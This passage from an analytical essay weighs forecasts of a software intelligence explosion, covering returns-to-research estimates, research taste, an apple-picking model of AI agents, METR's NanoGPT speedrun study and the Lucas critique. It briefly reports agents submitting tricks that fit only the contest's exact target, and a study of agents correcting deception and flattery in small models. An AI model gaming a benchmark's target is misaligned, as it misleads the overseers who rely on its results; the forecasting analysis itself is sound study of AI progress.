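The probability therefore follows from the median and adds no further evidence. The width of the range hardly affects it, since a factor of five on either side would give 56% and a factor of two would give 63%. The median matters much more. With a median of 0.8 and the original factor of three, the chance of acceleration would be about 40%.

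Davidson and Houlden also put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, but this separate result comes from simulations that begin with a sudden jump in the pace of software progress when full automation arrives. The jump ranges from 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold. Five AI researchers were surveyed on the same scenario, and their answers implied a jump of about 10-fold, or 28-fold when they estimated the sources of the speedup one by one. The model's own equation gives a 15-fold jump. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure because weaker AI systems may already have found many of the easy gains before full automation.

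An eightfold pace kept up for a year, with no further acceleration, would produce eight years of software progress. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so this equals four years of overall AI progress. With r at 1.2 and λα at 0.3, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and r drops below one a sixth of the way to the limit. In the middle of their range, most of the progress comes from the initial jump in pace. A much larger r matters mainly for more extreme outcomes, such as ten years of progress in one year, which they give a probability of about 20%.

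### The same evidence without the adjustments

Chan and colleagues use the human-era estimates more directly. Their paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Davidson is also an author, so the paper is not an independent check on his earlier work.

They take Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three kinds of AI software, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, and average the exponents to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

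The calculation depends on a λ above one, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. At that value, with the same r, reaching a tenfold pace would take about three years instead of a year and a half.

Chan and colleagues present the result as conditional on r staying at these levels and no other bottleneck emerging. They conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they note that this relies on limited data and stylised assumptions. They write that rising compute probably inflated the estimates and that leaving out improvements made after the main training probably lowered them. They also doubt that the equation holds for very large amounts of research labour, because some problems have to be solved in sequence. Davidson and Houlden quantified some of these concerns, but Chan and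 colleagues list them without adjusting r.

### Whether a wide range hides a guess

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts numbers on such concerns, but a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that its model had far more formal detail than its sparse evidence could support. The commenter said this would lead casual readers to think the forecast was better founded than it was.

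Davidson agreed that people could easily overestimate the evidence. He defended the formal model because it shows the reasoning, works out correctly what the assumptions imply and lets others put in their own values. He thought the forecast would have been worse without the simulation. This is a fair answer for r, because someone who doesn't believe the factor of 1.45 can replace it and see how the result changes. They couldn't do that with a bare statement that acceleration seems likely.

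He conceded more about the limits of software, which he had estimated by asking various people to guess how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain. He accepted that the true uncertainty was far wider than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would make very dramatic outcomes more likely. The last adjustment to r relies on the same guess. If software were 20 powers of ten from its limit instead of 10, r would end at about 1.4, and if it were only 5 away, r would end at about 0.7.

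## The view that the estimates are too low because AI can surpass human researchers in quality

Data on human research come from fields that added researchers of roughly the same ability, so they provide very little evidence about what happens when the researchers themselves become more capable, as AI researchers may with each new model. An estimate of r based on headcounts could therefore be accurate for human researchers and still produce forecasts that are too low for AI.

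### Whether enough people can replace one exceptional researcher

Davidson and Houlden count a smarter model as extra copies of a weaker one. A commenter on their post doubted that quality can be converted into quantity this way, because a few months into an acceleration, the best AI systems might make advances in a month that no number of people working in parallel could match in that time. The commenter imagined a clever person who could memorise and understand the entire internet. That person would approach the field differently and might find many ideas easy that everyone before had found almost impossible. The speed at which earlier researchers ran out of easy ideas would then be a poor guide to the newcomer's progress in the first year.

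How much researcher quality matters depends on how a field makes progress. Historians of science disagree about whether a few geniuses drive it, and the answer probably varies between disciplines. If improving AI mostly means trying many variations and keeping the ones that work, having many researchers helps a lot. But if it comes to depend on understanding something very complicated, one researcher who understands it may contribute more than many who don't.

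Tadepalli makes the same objection with a real person. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and the standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does. This is because people enter the equation only through R^λ, which has no upper limit. A lower λ only raises the number of students needed. If one researcher makes progress ten times as fast as one student, matching that pace takes about 46 students when λ is 0.6 and about 2,150 when λ is 0.3.

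Tadepalli finds this implausible. His own model divides research into tasks that AI either can or cannot do, so extra copies don't help with a task that AI cannot do. Within each task, though, he still treats an AI that does the work outstandingly as equivalent to one that does it adequately and cheaply. He concedes that his objection applies there too, but thinks the assumption is more plausible for one task than for research as a whole.

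### Converting quality into copies

A forecaster who wants to use human-era estimates needs some exchange rate, however rough. Cunningham and colleagues suggest writing effective AI labour as

C^γ · K

K is the compute that runs the AI researchers, and C is their capability. Cunningham and colleagues define C as e raised to the power of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how much quality is worth relative to quantity. If γ were zero, a better model would be no more useful than a worse one that cost the same to run.

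One index point multiplies C by e, so it multiplies effective AI labour by e^γ. Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3 from a 2023 report by Villalobos and Atkinson on the trade-off between using compute to train a model and using it to run one. At those values, each additional point has the same effect as 16% to 35% more copies, and these gains compound.

| Gain in index points | Equivalent increase in copies, γ = 0.15 | Equivalent increase in copies, γ = 0.3 |
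|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 times | 1.35 times |
| 4.5 | 2 times | 3.9 times |
| 10 | 4.5 times | 20 times |
| 16 | 11 times | 120 times |

The 4.5-point row corresponds to one doubling of training efficiency, based on the historical relation between the index and training compute. Each doubling of efficiency would then be equivalent, through quality alone, to one or two doublings of the workforce. Davidson and Houlden allow one and a half doublings for better models, which is in the middle of that range.

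Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 are sixteen points apart, so the last row can be used to test the formula. If 120 copies of the older model could not do the research that one copy of the newer model can, then either γ is above 0.3 or no constant γ fits.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that their range is out of date. They got it by dividing an estimate from one study by an estimate from another, which used different tasks and a different generation of models. Because γ is an exponent, the effect of an error in it grows with the gap in ability. Doubling γ from 0.15 to 0.3 changes the result little when the gap is one point, but elevenfold when it is sixteen.

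How well numbers make up for a lack of ability also depends on the task. They do so quite well when an automatic checker can pick out the right answer. For example, a model that solves a maths problem once in every 100 attempts has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300. But if 300 copies each propose a research direction and none of them can tell which is best, the extra proposals don't give the lab a better plan. So γ could be fairly low for speeding up a piece of code, where a timer shows at once whether the new version is faster, and much higher for deciding what the lab should work on next year.

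### An exchange rate based on people

In his reply, Davidson agreed with the commenter that most of the progress would probably come from more capable AI rather than more copies. He uses differences between human researchers to estimate how much better quality speeds up progress. If a researcher one standard deviation better than average is worth three average ones, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast, then making every researcher one standard deviation better also makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He then assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies the pace by 1.5 again.

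A researcher who made progress ten times as fast as average would be 5.7 standard deviations above average and would count as about 500 average researchers. Davidson accepted that in reality perhaps no number of average people could match such a person. He thought converting ability into a number of researchers could still give the right answer, because it assumes both that ability translates into copies at all and that additional copies never stop being useful. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but he thought their errors roughly cancel. The result depends only on each further step in ability adding as much as the last.

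The size of the gain from higher quality is uncertain even within the human range. Davidson's forecast implied that ten times as much effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would make researchers' progress four times as fast. When he recalculated from a survey of lab researchers and another forecaster's estimate of the compute needed to reach expert level, he got 2.2 times. Over three tenfold increases, the first figure gives a 64-fold speedup and the second about an 11-fold one. He said he might have given quality too much weight, but the lower figure seemed wrong to him because it implied that doubling effective training compute was worth less than doubling the number of copies.

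Survey respondents also thought that replacing everyone with top researchers would speed up progress 2.5-fold at a real lab, but 6.25-fold at an imaginary lab staffed entirely by median researchers. A real lab has less to gain because it already has some very good researchers and can let them decide what everyone else works on.

### What quality would have to add

AI labour is only one part of research effort, so better models raise R by less than they raise AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect on R by multiplying γ by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. They use spending as a guide to how much each input contributes.

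They calculate that if r is one, each index point has to add about 15% to research effort for an acceleration to sustain itself. To meet that threshold, a lab would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if γ is 0.3, and even the entire budget would fall just short if γ is 0.15. Labs don't publish this share, but it seems to be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

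A cruder calculation does not use γ. Anthropic's engineers reported in a company survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points since February 2025 and got about 9% per point, below the threshold of 15%. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true value even lower.

This evidence against the view is weaker than it looks, because it averages over models that were mostly poor researchers. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to rise, and note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 improved research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over the past two years could therefore be too low for the next two, for much the same reason that estimates from human researchers might be too low.

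### Research taste

In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project expects improvements in one kind of quality, research taste, to be the main driver of any acceleration that comes from software alone. Research taste is skill at choosing what to try, including setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model treats it separately from coding, which lets a lab carry out experiments faster. As coding is automated, the lab becomes limited by the compute available for experiments, so further gains in coding speed help less and less. Better taste remains useful when compute is scarce because it gets more out of each experiment.

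The evaluation nonprofit METR leaves research taste out of its model of when AI will automate research. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR acknowledges that progress after automation could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

No one has observed superhuman taste in AI research, so the AI Futures Project extrapolates from differences between people. It estimates how much more value the best researcher at a company gets from an experiment than the median researcher. It then assumes that each further step of the same size multiplies the value by about the same factor. One of its milestones, the superintelligent AI researcher, is two of these steps above the best human. If the factor is 4, such a system would get 16 times as much value from each experiment as the best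 human and 64 times as much as the median researcher.

The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives the latest estimates. The "taste slope" in the table is the model's setting for how quickly AI taste improves as AI systems become more capable.

| Forecaster | Best researcher relative to median | Superintelligent researcher relative to best human | Taste slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland, before the update | 3.7 times | 14 times | 2.1 |
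| Eli Lifland | 4 times | 16 times | 2.3 |
| Brendan Halstead | 4.35 times | 19 times | 2.69 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 4 times | 16 times | 3 |

Lifland raised both of his estimates because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched the taste of human experts on tasks with checkable answers. The three forecasters agree closely on the gap between median and top researchers, but the forecasting model's reliability depends on the assumption that the pattern continues above the human range.

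A survey of twelve people gives that assumption some support up to the level of the best researcher. Respondents estimated how much taste adds at different levels, and by their estimates each standard deviation of taste adds about as much between the 90th percentile and the best researcher as between the median and the best. The commenter's argument might suggest that the value should rise towards the top, since the most able person can reach ideas that nobody else can. The survey shows neither a rise nor a fall, but with twelve people guessing about their own field, it would probably have detected only a large effect.

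Evidence on the research taste of current models is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Models did far worse on TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), an Anthropic benchmark in which they predict which of several safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Human experts scored 77%, while Claude Fable 5 was narrowly above chance and none of the other leading models was clearly better than guessing.

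The results may differ because the tests measure different things. P-Zero used tasks with checkable answers, whereas Anthropic deliberately chose judgements that are hard to check and used agreement among people as the standard. TASTE can show that a model's judgement is worse than an expert's but not that it is better, because a model with better judgement would lose marks whenever it disagreed with the experts. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post on LessWrong, ranked papers by how fast they collected citations to try to avoid this problem. That standard is based on what happened after publication, although papers can also gain citations for being fashionable.

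### Ceilings and experiments

Improvements in research taste may only raise productivity up to a limit. If one in 20 of a lab's experiments leads to an improvement, a researcher who always picked the right one would be 20 times as productive, and better selection alone could not raise productivity further. But a researcher might also think of more valuable experiments than the lab had considered, so the true limit could be much higher. The AI Futures Project includes a limit on taste in its model, which makes the gains at very high levels smaller than a pure exponential would give. The value of that limit is a guess, and it affects the forecast most at levels for which nobody has data.

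AI researchers would also still have to run experiments. *You can't skip exploration* describes research output as depending on how many experiments researchers run, how much they learn from each one and how well they choose what to explore. Superhuman taste improves the choice and perhaps the learning, but it doesn't shorten a two-week training run. Taste also comes partly from experience. A model could learn much of it from textbooks and old research logs, but some of that knowledge goes out of date as methods change, and replacing it takes new experiments.

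The AI Futures Project lowered its forecasts for a related reason. Until the 2026 update, its model applied each software improvement to the AI researchers immediately. In practice, a lab has to train a new model before it can use most improvements. The update added that delay, which made very fast acceleration less likely, however good the AI researchers' taste was.

The argument from quality still applies despite these limits, because a lab whose researchers choose experiments well needs fewer of them to make the same progress. But the limits suggest that a 16-fold gain in the value of each experiment would be harder to reach than the extrapolation implies.

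### A single jump or a continuing rise

Even a very large gain in quality might not make progress keep accelerating. Let Q stand for the quality of each AI researcher, measured as the number of today's AI researchers it could replace. Adding Q to the earlier equation for fully automated research on a fixed stock of compute, c, gives

g_A = δ · (Q · c · A)^λ · A^(−β)

Suppose Q rises fourfold once and then stays there. With λ at 0.6, progress immediately becomes 2.3 times as fast. But the exponent on A is still λ − β, so neither r nor its threshold of one changes. With r at 0.83, the value for chess, the jump would still matter a great deal, because efficiency would have to double nearly ten times, an almost thousandfold improvement, before progress slowed to its original pace.

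Quality affects whether progress accelerates only if it keeps rising as the software improves. If Q grows in proportion to A^q, the exponent on A becomes λ(1 + q) − β, and progress accelerates when r is greater than 1/(1 + q). With r at 0.83, a q of just over 0.2 is enough, which means each doubling of efficiency makes each AI researcher about 15% better. In that case, a forecaster who compared r with one would wrongly predict a slowdown, even if the human-era value of r were exactly right for AI.

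The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for an acceleration that better research taste alone can sustain, without more compute or better coding. In Tadepalli's model, learning to do more kinds of research task cannot sustain an acceleration unless efficiency also improves, because the lab has to spread the same compute over more tasks.

The need for experiment compute raises the threshold for r again. In Davidson and Houlden's middle case, each doubling of efficiency gives two doublings of effective AI labour, so q is one, but thinking makes up only half of research effort. If r counts compute as well as people, the two adjustments cancel and the threshold returns to one. If quality then stopped improving, so that each doubling of efficiency only doubled the number of copies, r would have to exceed two. Ho and Whitfill, who count compute, estimate that r is 0.96 for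 OpenAI.

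## The view that the estimates are too high because AI agents exhaust the easy improvements

Extra copies of a mediocre researcher may be a poor substitute for one excellent researcher. This is a reason to expect faster progress than the estimates from human researchers imply if AI surpasses people, but slower progress while AI falls short of them. A lab could run a million copies of a limited model, and all of them could get stuck at the same point. The estimates would then be too high, because the human researchers they are based on kept finding difficult improvements after the easy ones ran out.

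### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent, a model that plans and runs its own experiments, to a robot picking apples in an orchard. The robot is cheap and picks the low apples, which stand for the easy improvements, faster than a person could. But it can't reach the top of the tree, and adding more robots of the same height wouldn't change that.

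Let h be the share of all possible improvements within an agent's reach. H and M are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and u and v are the rates at which a dollar of each finds improvements that nobody has made yet. The share still to be found is

h · e^(−uH − vM) + (1 − h) · e^(−uH)

The part before the plus sign covers improvements that both people and agents can find, so it shrinks no matter which of them does the work. The part after it covers improvements that only people can find. That part does not contain M, so spending on agents does not reduce it.

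Suppose agents can find 30% of the improvements, and find those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. The table compares a team of people with a team of agents on the same budget.

| Budget, relative to break-even | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 8% | 17% |
| Break-even | 29% | 29% |
| Double | 50% | 30% |
| Four times | 75% | 30% |

The agents perform as well as the people at the break-even budget. Doubling that budget raises the people's result to 50% but the agents' by only one percentage point.

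A lab that wants the most for its money should start with agents and switch to people once an extra dollar buys the same from either. If agents are the better buy at the start, the switch comes when spending on them reaches

M = (1/v) · ln[h(v − u) / ((1 − h)u)]

In the example, that is about 40% of the break-even budget. The formula does not include the lab's total budget, so a richer lab would spend all its extra money on people. After the switch, people reduce what is left at the same proportional rate as before the lab used agents, so the agents have produced a single jump in progress and no lasting acceleration.

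Even unlimited spending on agents achieves only as much as spending ln(1/(1 − h))/u on people. In the example, this amount is about 4% more than the break-even budget, so the break-even budget is a good estimate of the most these agents can contribute.

Cunningham and Shetty also build their model into the idea production function. The elasticity of human effort stays constant, as the human-era estimates assume, while the elasticity of agents' effort declines as agents use up the improvements they can reach. An r estimated from human researchers could therefore be right for them even though the returns to any one generation of agents fall towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues exclude this possibility when they combine people and AI into a single measure of research effort.

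The model also predicts that agents will do worse on code that other agents have already improved, so running an agent twice gives less than twice the benefit. On a loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents' total contribution to a well-studied problem in March 2026 was equivalent to between a week and a month of professional work.

### Six models on one training task

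In July, METR (2026) measured the break-even budget, which it named the expenditure horizon, for several models on a real task, the NanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight GPUs (the chips used for AI). Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up.

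To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They had spent about 142 hours, much of it on ideas that failed, to set six records that together made training 9.8% faster. METR also had a language model estimate the hours spent on every record, then raised the model's estimates by 58% to match what the contributors reported. This gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

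Six models then worked alone, starting from record 78, when training took about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on model fees and computing over five days. METR re-ran their solutions to separate real gains from noise, and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real gains. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, but they depend heavily on the price of human labour. METR recalculated them at lower and higher prices.

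| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon, Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

People and agents have made equal gains at the horizon, so dividing each horizon by the human cost per percentage point gives the agent's gain at that level of spending. GPT-5.5 gained about 0.92% after $2,300 and 0.94% after $9,400. Quadrupling the spending added almost nothing, whereas people would have gained nearly three more percentage points at $2,500 each. The agent's gains therefore level off regardless of the price of human work, although that price does affect the horizon.

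The agents' ideas were mostly small adjustments. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to adopt, but he called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said they would be less useful for other models. He rejected some tricks that worked only because they fitted this contest's exact target. One of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way to load training data, impressed him as the kind of change people often contribute.

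### How much one speedrun can show

METR's study is the most direct comparison so far of the returns to human and AI research. The human-era estimates include no AI researchers, and surveys of lab staff measure how much AI helps people. In earlier benchmarks such as RE-Bench, agents also did better on small budgets and people did better on large ones. RE-Bench plotted the performance of both against spending but left out the cost of experiments. METR included the cost of agents' experiments and measured an agent's ability by the point where its curve crosses the human one. The test used a program that people had already spent about 1,650 hours improving.

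This evidence still comes from only one task, and its estimates of human costs are rough. They leave out the work behind published papers that contributors drew on, so the true cost of a 1% gain may be higher. They also leave out computing, which was a small expense for the contributors but made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks its set-up led agents to run experiments inefficiently. A cheaper set-up would let agents reach the same gains sooner, though METR doubts it would raise their largest gain.

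Starting from record 78 probably put the agents at a disadvantage, because that record already included improvements made by AI. METR had also tried starting from an older record, but the models knew later solutions from their training data.

The hours human contributors needed for each further 1% gain did not rise while training speed roughly doubled. That implies a β of about zero, which would make r very large and is far from the estimates for other software. METR doubts this pattern would hold over a wider range. Contributors said their tools and intuition had improved as ideas became harder to find, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

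Evidence that agents find only shallow ideas is also weak. An earlier note by METR (2026) classified 77 speedrun records by how original and difficult the idea behind each one was. The four that credited an AI system were shallow or moderate, but so were many recent human records. Four cases are too few to show whether agents are limited or whether deep ideas are rare.

### Research questions without a score

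Agents in a speedrun can test every idea by timing it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no such score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and GPUs for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as conference submissions.

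The agents surveyed the literature and did all the engineering, which included fixing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with hypotheses similar to the authors', then dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviews identified many of the problems the authors later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research.

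Both agents left about 60% of their model budget unspent, although they were encouraged to use it and their papers fell short of their own standard. This is a worse sign for returns to research than the flattening curve in the speedrun, because extra money there still bought small gains, while these agents found no good use for it.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues add that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a fixed score. If it depends mostly on improving a fixed score, these failures matter less.

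### When one component holds back the rest

Even agents with high returns on one kind of problem may do little for AI progress as a whole. The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe end for this reason, and the same effect can distort r. Suppose training consists of two processes whose compute costs add up, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If AI improves only A₂, the efficiency of one process, the elasticity of overall efficiency A to A₂ is that process's share of the remaining compute cost. When the process makes up half the cost, a 1% gain in A₂ raises A by 0.5%. Once A₂ has improved tenfold, the process makes up only 9% of the cost, and a further 1% gain raises A by 0.09%. If r were 1.32 for the process alone, it would be 0.66 for overall efficiency at the start and 0.12 after the tenfold improvement. A forecaster who measured r only where AI works well would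 therefore badly overestimate r for overall efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and least with new model designs. An attempt at the NanoGPT speedrun takes less than two minutes, but testing whether a new training method works at the largest scale may cost millions of dollars in computing. In this respect, the speedrun was easier for agents than much frontier research would be.

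Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which make AI useful in the wider economy but don't feed back into research. Algorithmic efficiency could keep accelerating while broad capabilities lag behind, for example because they need data that nobody has. An estimate of r might then be accurate for algorithms but still lead to forecasts that overstate AI's effects elsewhere.

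In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors write that the evidence for any of these limits is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Where agents outperform people

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

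Agents can speed up one training program 52-fold and another by only 1.5%, and the starting code probably explains much of the difference. NanoGPT contributors had already made their program about 30 times as fast before METR's agents began, and Anthropic warns that its speed-ups depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. The apple-picking model also predicts large gains when nobody has yet made the easy improvements. Anthropic's figures include only one human result, after less than a day's work, so they can't show whether a person with several weeks would overtake the model.

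Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a broader success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents look for training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery of the user. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem, for up to 48 hours or until their results stopped improving. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method.

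The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. The agents' methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which is evidence against the view that people must find the promising directions first.

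The comparison gave the agents an advantage, though, because people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct contest. Their study shows that agents can make cheap, useful progress on problems with a clear score, but it has no human curve to compare with the agents' at larger budgets.

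Anthropic argues more generally against the importance of hard ideas, saying that major breakthroughs in AI are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that can do only this kind of work might still find most of the improvements that matter. In the apple-picking model, h would already be large.

### Whether each new model reaches higher

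A new AI model can be better than an old one by achieving the same gain for less money or by getting further before its returns flatten. In the apple-picking model, these improvements are very different, because a cheaper agent still stops at the same height. Comparing AI models by the cost of reaching a fixed score can hide the difference. METR (2026) points out in a companion note that this cost exists only for AI models that can reach the score.

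Newer models got further on the NanoGPT speedrun. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 levelled off almost at once, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept improving until they had spent thousands of dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted that METR had not tested the next models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.

The AI company Prime Intellect did test them, on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models. The runs started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap between the two, Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. Fable 5 worked for longer, almost nine days against three for Opus 4.8. But after 24 hours it had already reached 3,010 steps, slightly better than the 3,018 that Opus 4.8 reached in three days.

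So the limit does seem to rise a lot with newer models. However, Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs, and the best ideas all resembled published ones. The models also did not reach the human record. Newer models may be getting further with familiar kinds of ideas, which would not show that they can find the ideas that took people months to invent.

In one version of Cunningham and Shetty's model, the agents' limits rise because improvements found by one generation extend the reach of the next. Let f be the density of improvements just above the agents' current reach, and k the extra reach that each improvement gives the next generation. Progress sustains itself without further human work if f · k is greater than one. Suppose reach grows by 10 percentage points in one generation. If f · k is 0.8, it grows by 8 points in the next and 6.4 in the one after, and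 the total gain never exceeds 50 points. If f · k is 1.2, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, until agents can reach everything people can.

Returns fall towards zero if a lab runs more copies of the same model, but if it trains a better model, they depend on how much further that model can reach. An r estimated from human researchers describes neither case. Extra reach also becomes more valuable as agents approach human ability. Raising h from 0.3 to 0.5 almost doubles the amount of human work that agents could replace, and the limit on that amount disappears when h reaches one. The estimates from human researchers might then apply, provided that agents and people run out of ideas at the same rate.

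Nobody has measured f · k. The gains from one model to the next are a poor guide to it, because human researchers and growing compute also helped produce the newer models. To estimate it, a lab would have to know how much of a model's extra reach came from improvements that earlier agents had found.

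## The view that the estimates are not structural: the Lucas critique

Some forecasters think AI will get more out of each unit of research effort than people do, and others think less, but both start from the human-era value of r and adjust it. A more basic objection is that there may be no stable number to adjust. The human-era r was estimated from years when companies hired people quickly and bought ever more chips. If it depends on those conditions, it may not hold under others.

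Economists call a quantity structural if it stays the same when conditions change. Whether the quantities in economic models were structural became a major concern in the 1970s, when governments used large statistical models to choose between policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that these models could not forecast the effects of a new policy, because their equations reflected how people behaved under the old one. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

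### Why the Phillips curve could not be relied on

The Phillips curve is the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The main forecasting models of the time implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation.

Lucas showed how this relation could appear in the data without giving governments that option. When the price of a seller's product goes up, the seller can't tell at once whether customers want more of it or all prices are rising, so the seller produces a little more. Output therefore rises when inflation is higher than people expected, but expected inflation has no effect on it.

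Suppose output rises by half a per cent for each percentage point of unexpected inflation, and that inflation has averaged 2% for so long that everyone expects 2%. Then

output above trend, in per cent = 0.5 × (inflation − 2) = 0.5 × inflation − 1

An economist who fits a line to data from those years will find a slope of 0.5 and a constant of −1, and the fit will be good. According to the line, 6% inflation would keep output 2% above trend permanently. But if the government adopts that policy, people come to expect 6% inflation. The constant depends on expected inflation, so it falls to −3 and the extra output disappears.

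The slope can change too, because in Lucas's model it depends on how much of the variation in a seller's price usually comes from demand for that product. If product demand and general inflation contribute equally, the slope is half its maximum. If erratic policy then quadruples the variance of general inflation, the slope falls to a fifth of its maximum, because sellers learn that most price rises come from general inflation.

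The resulting errors can be large. Lucas considered how a tax credit affects investment. Forecasters had assumed that firms expected the credit to be permanent, but a temporary credit gives firms a reason to invest before it ends. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, he calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the standard forecast, although he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce that somewhat.

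Lucas did not dispute that the models made good short-term forecasts. But forecasters kept them accurate by refitting the equations, adjusting the constants after a run of errors in one direction and mostly ignoring data from before 1947. A model maintained this way can predict the next quarter well and still be useless for comparing policies. Similarly, a forecaster who re-estimates r every year might predict next year's AI progress accurately for a long time, but that accuracy would be little evidence that the estimate applies to automated research.

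### Relations that depend on everything else staying the same

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, had already described a more general form of the problem. He imagined testing a car on a flat, dry road to measure how its top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. The measured relationship might be very accurate, and sufficient for driving at a chosen speed. But the tester would learn nothing about how the car works, and the relationship could fail as soon as any working part changed.

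Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy, because it holds only while many other relations hold too. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy, since they describe some parts of the car whatever happens to the others. A relation has more autonomy the more kinds of change it could hold under, and Haavelmo thought that judging this took intuition and factual knowledge as well as logic.

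He also explained why a fragile relation can look reliable. A factor that could have a large influence can have none in a particular set of data because it hardly varied while the data were collected. Economists then drop the factor because a simpler equation fits just as well. When the factor does change, the equation fails and they see a structural break, a lasting change in the relation between variables that makes forecasts based on earlier data fail.

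People did almost all the research behind the human-era estimates, so the kind of researcher hardly varied. Even if the kind of researcher has an enormous effect on λ or β, data from that era could not show it. A good fit to the human era is therefore no evidence that the exponents would be the same for AI.

Haavelmo's reasoning extends naturally to returns to research, though neither he nor Lucas wrote about them. Two relations produced the steady progress of the human era: the idea production function and the growth of research effort, which depended on how fast companies hired people and bought machines. Together they give g_A = r · g_R, so algorithmic efficiency grows steadily as long as research effort does.

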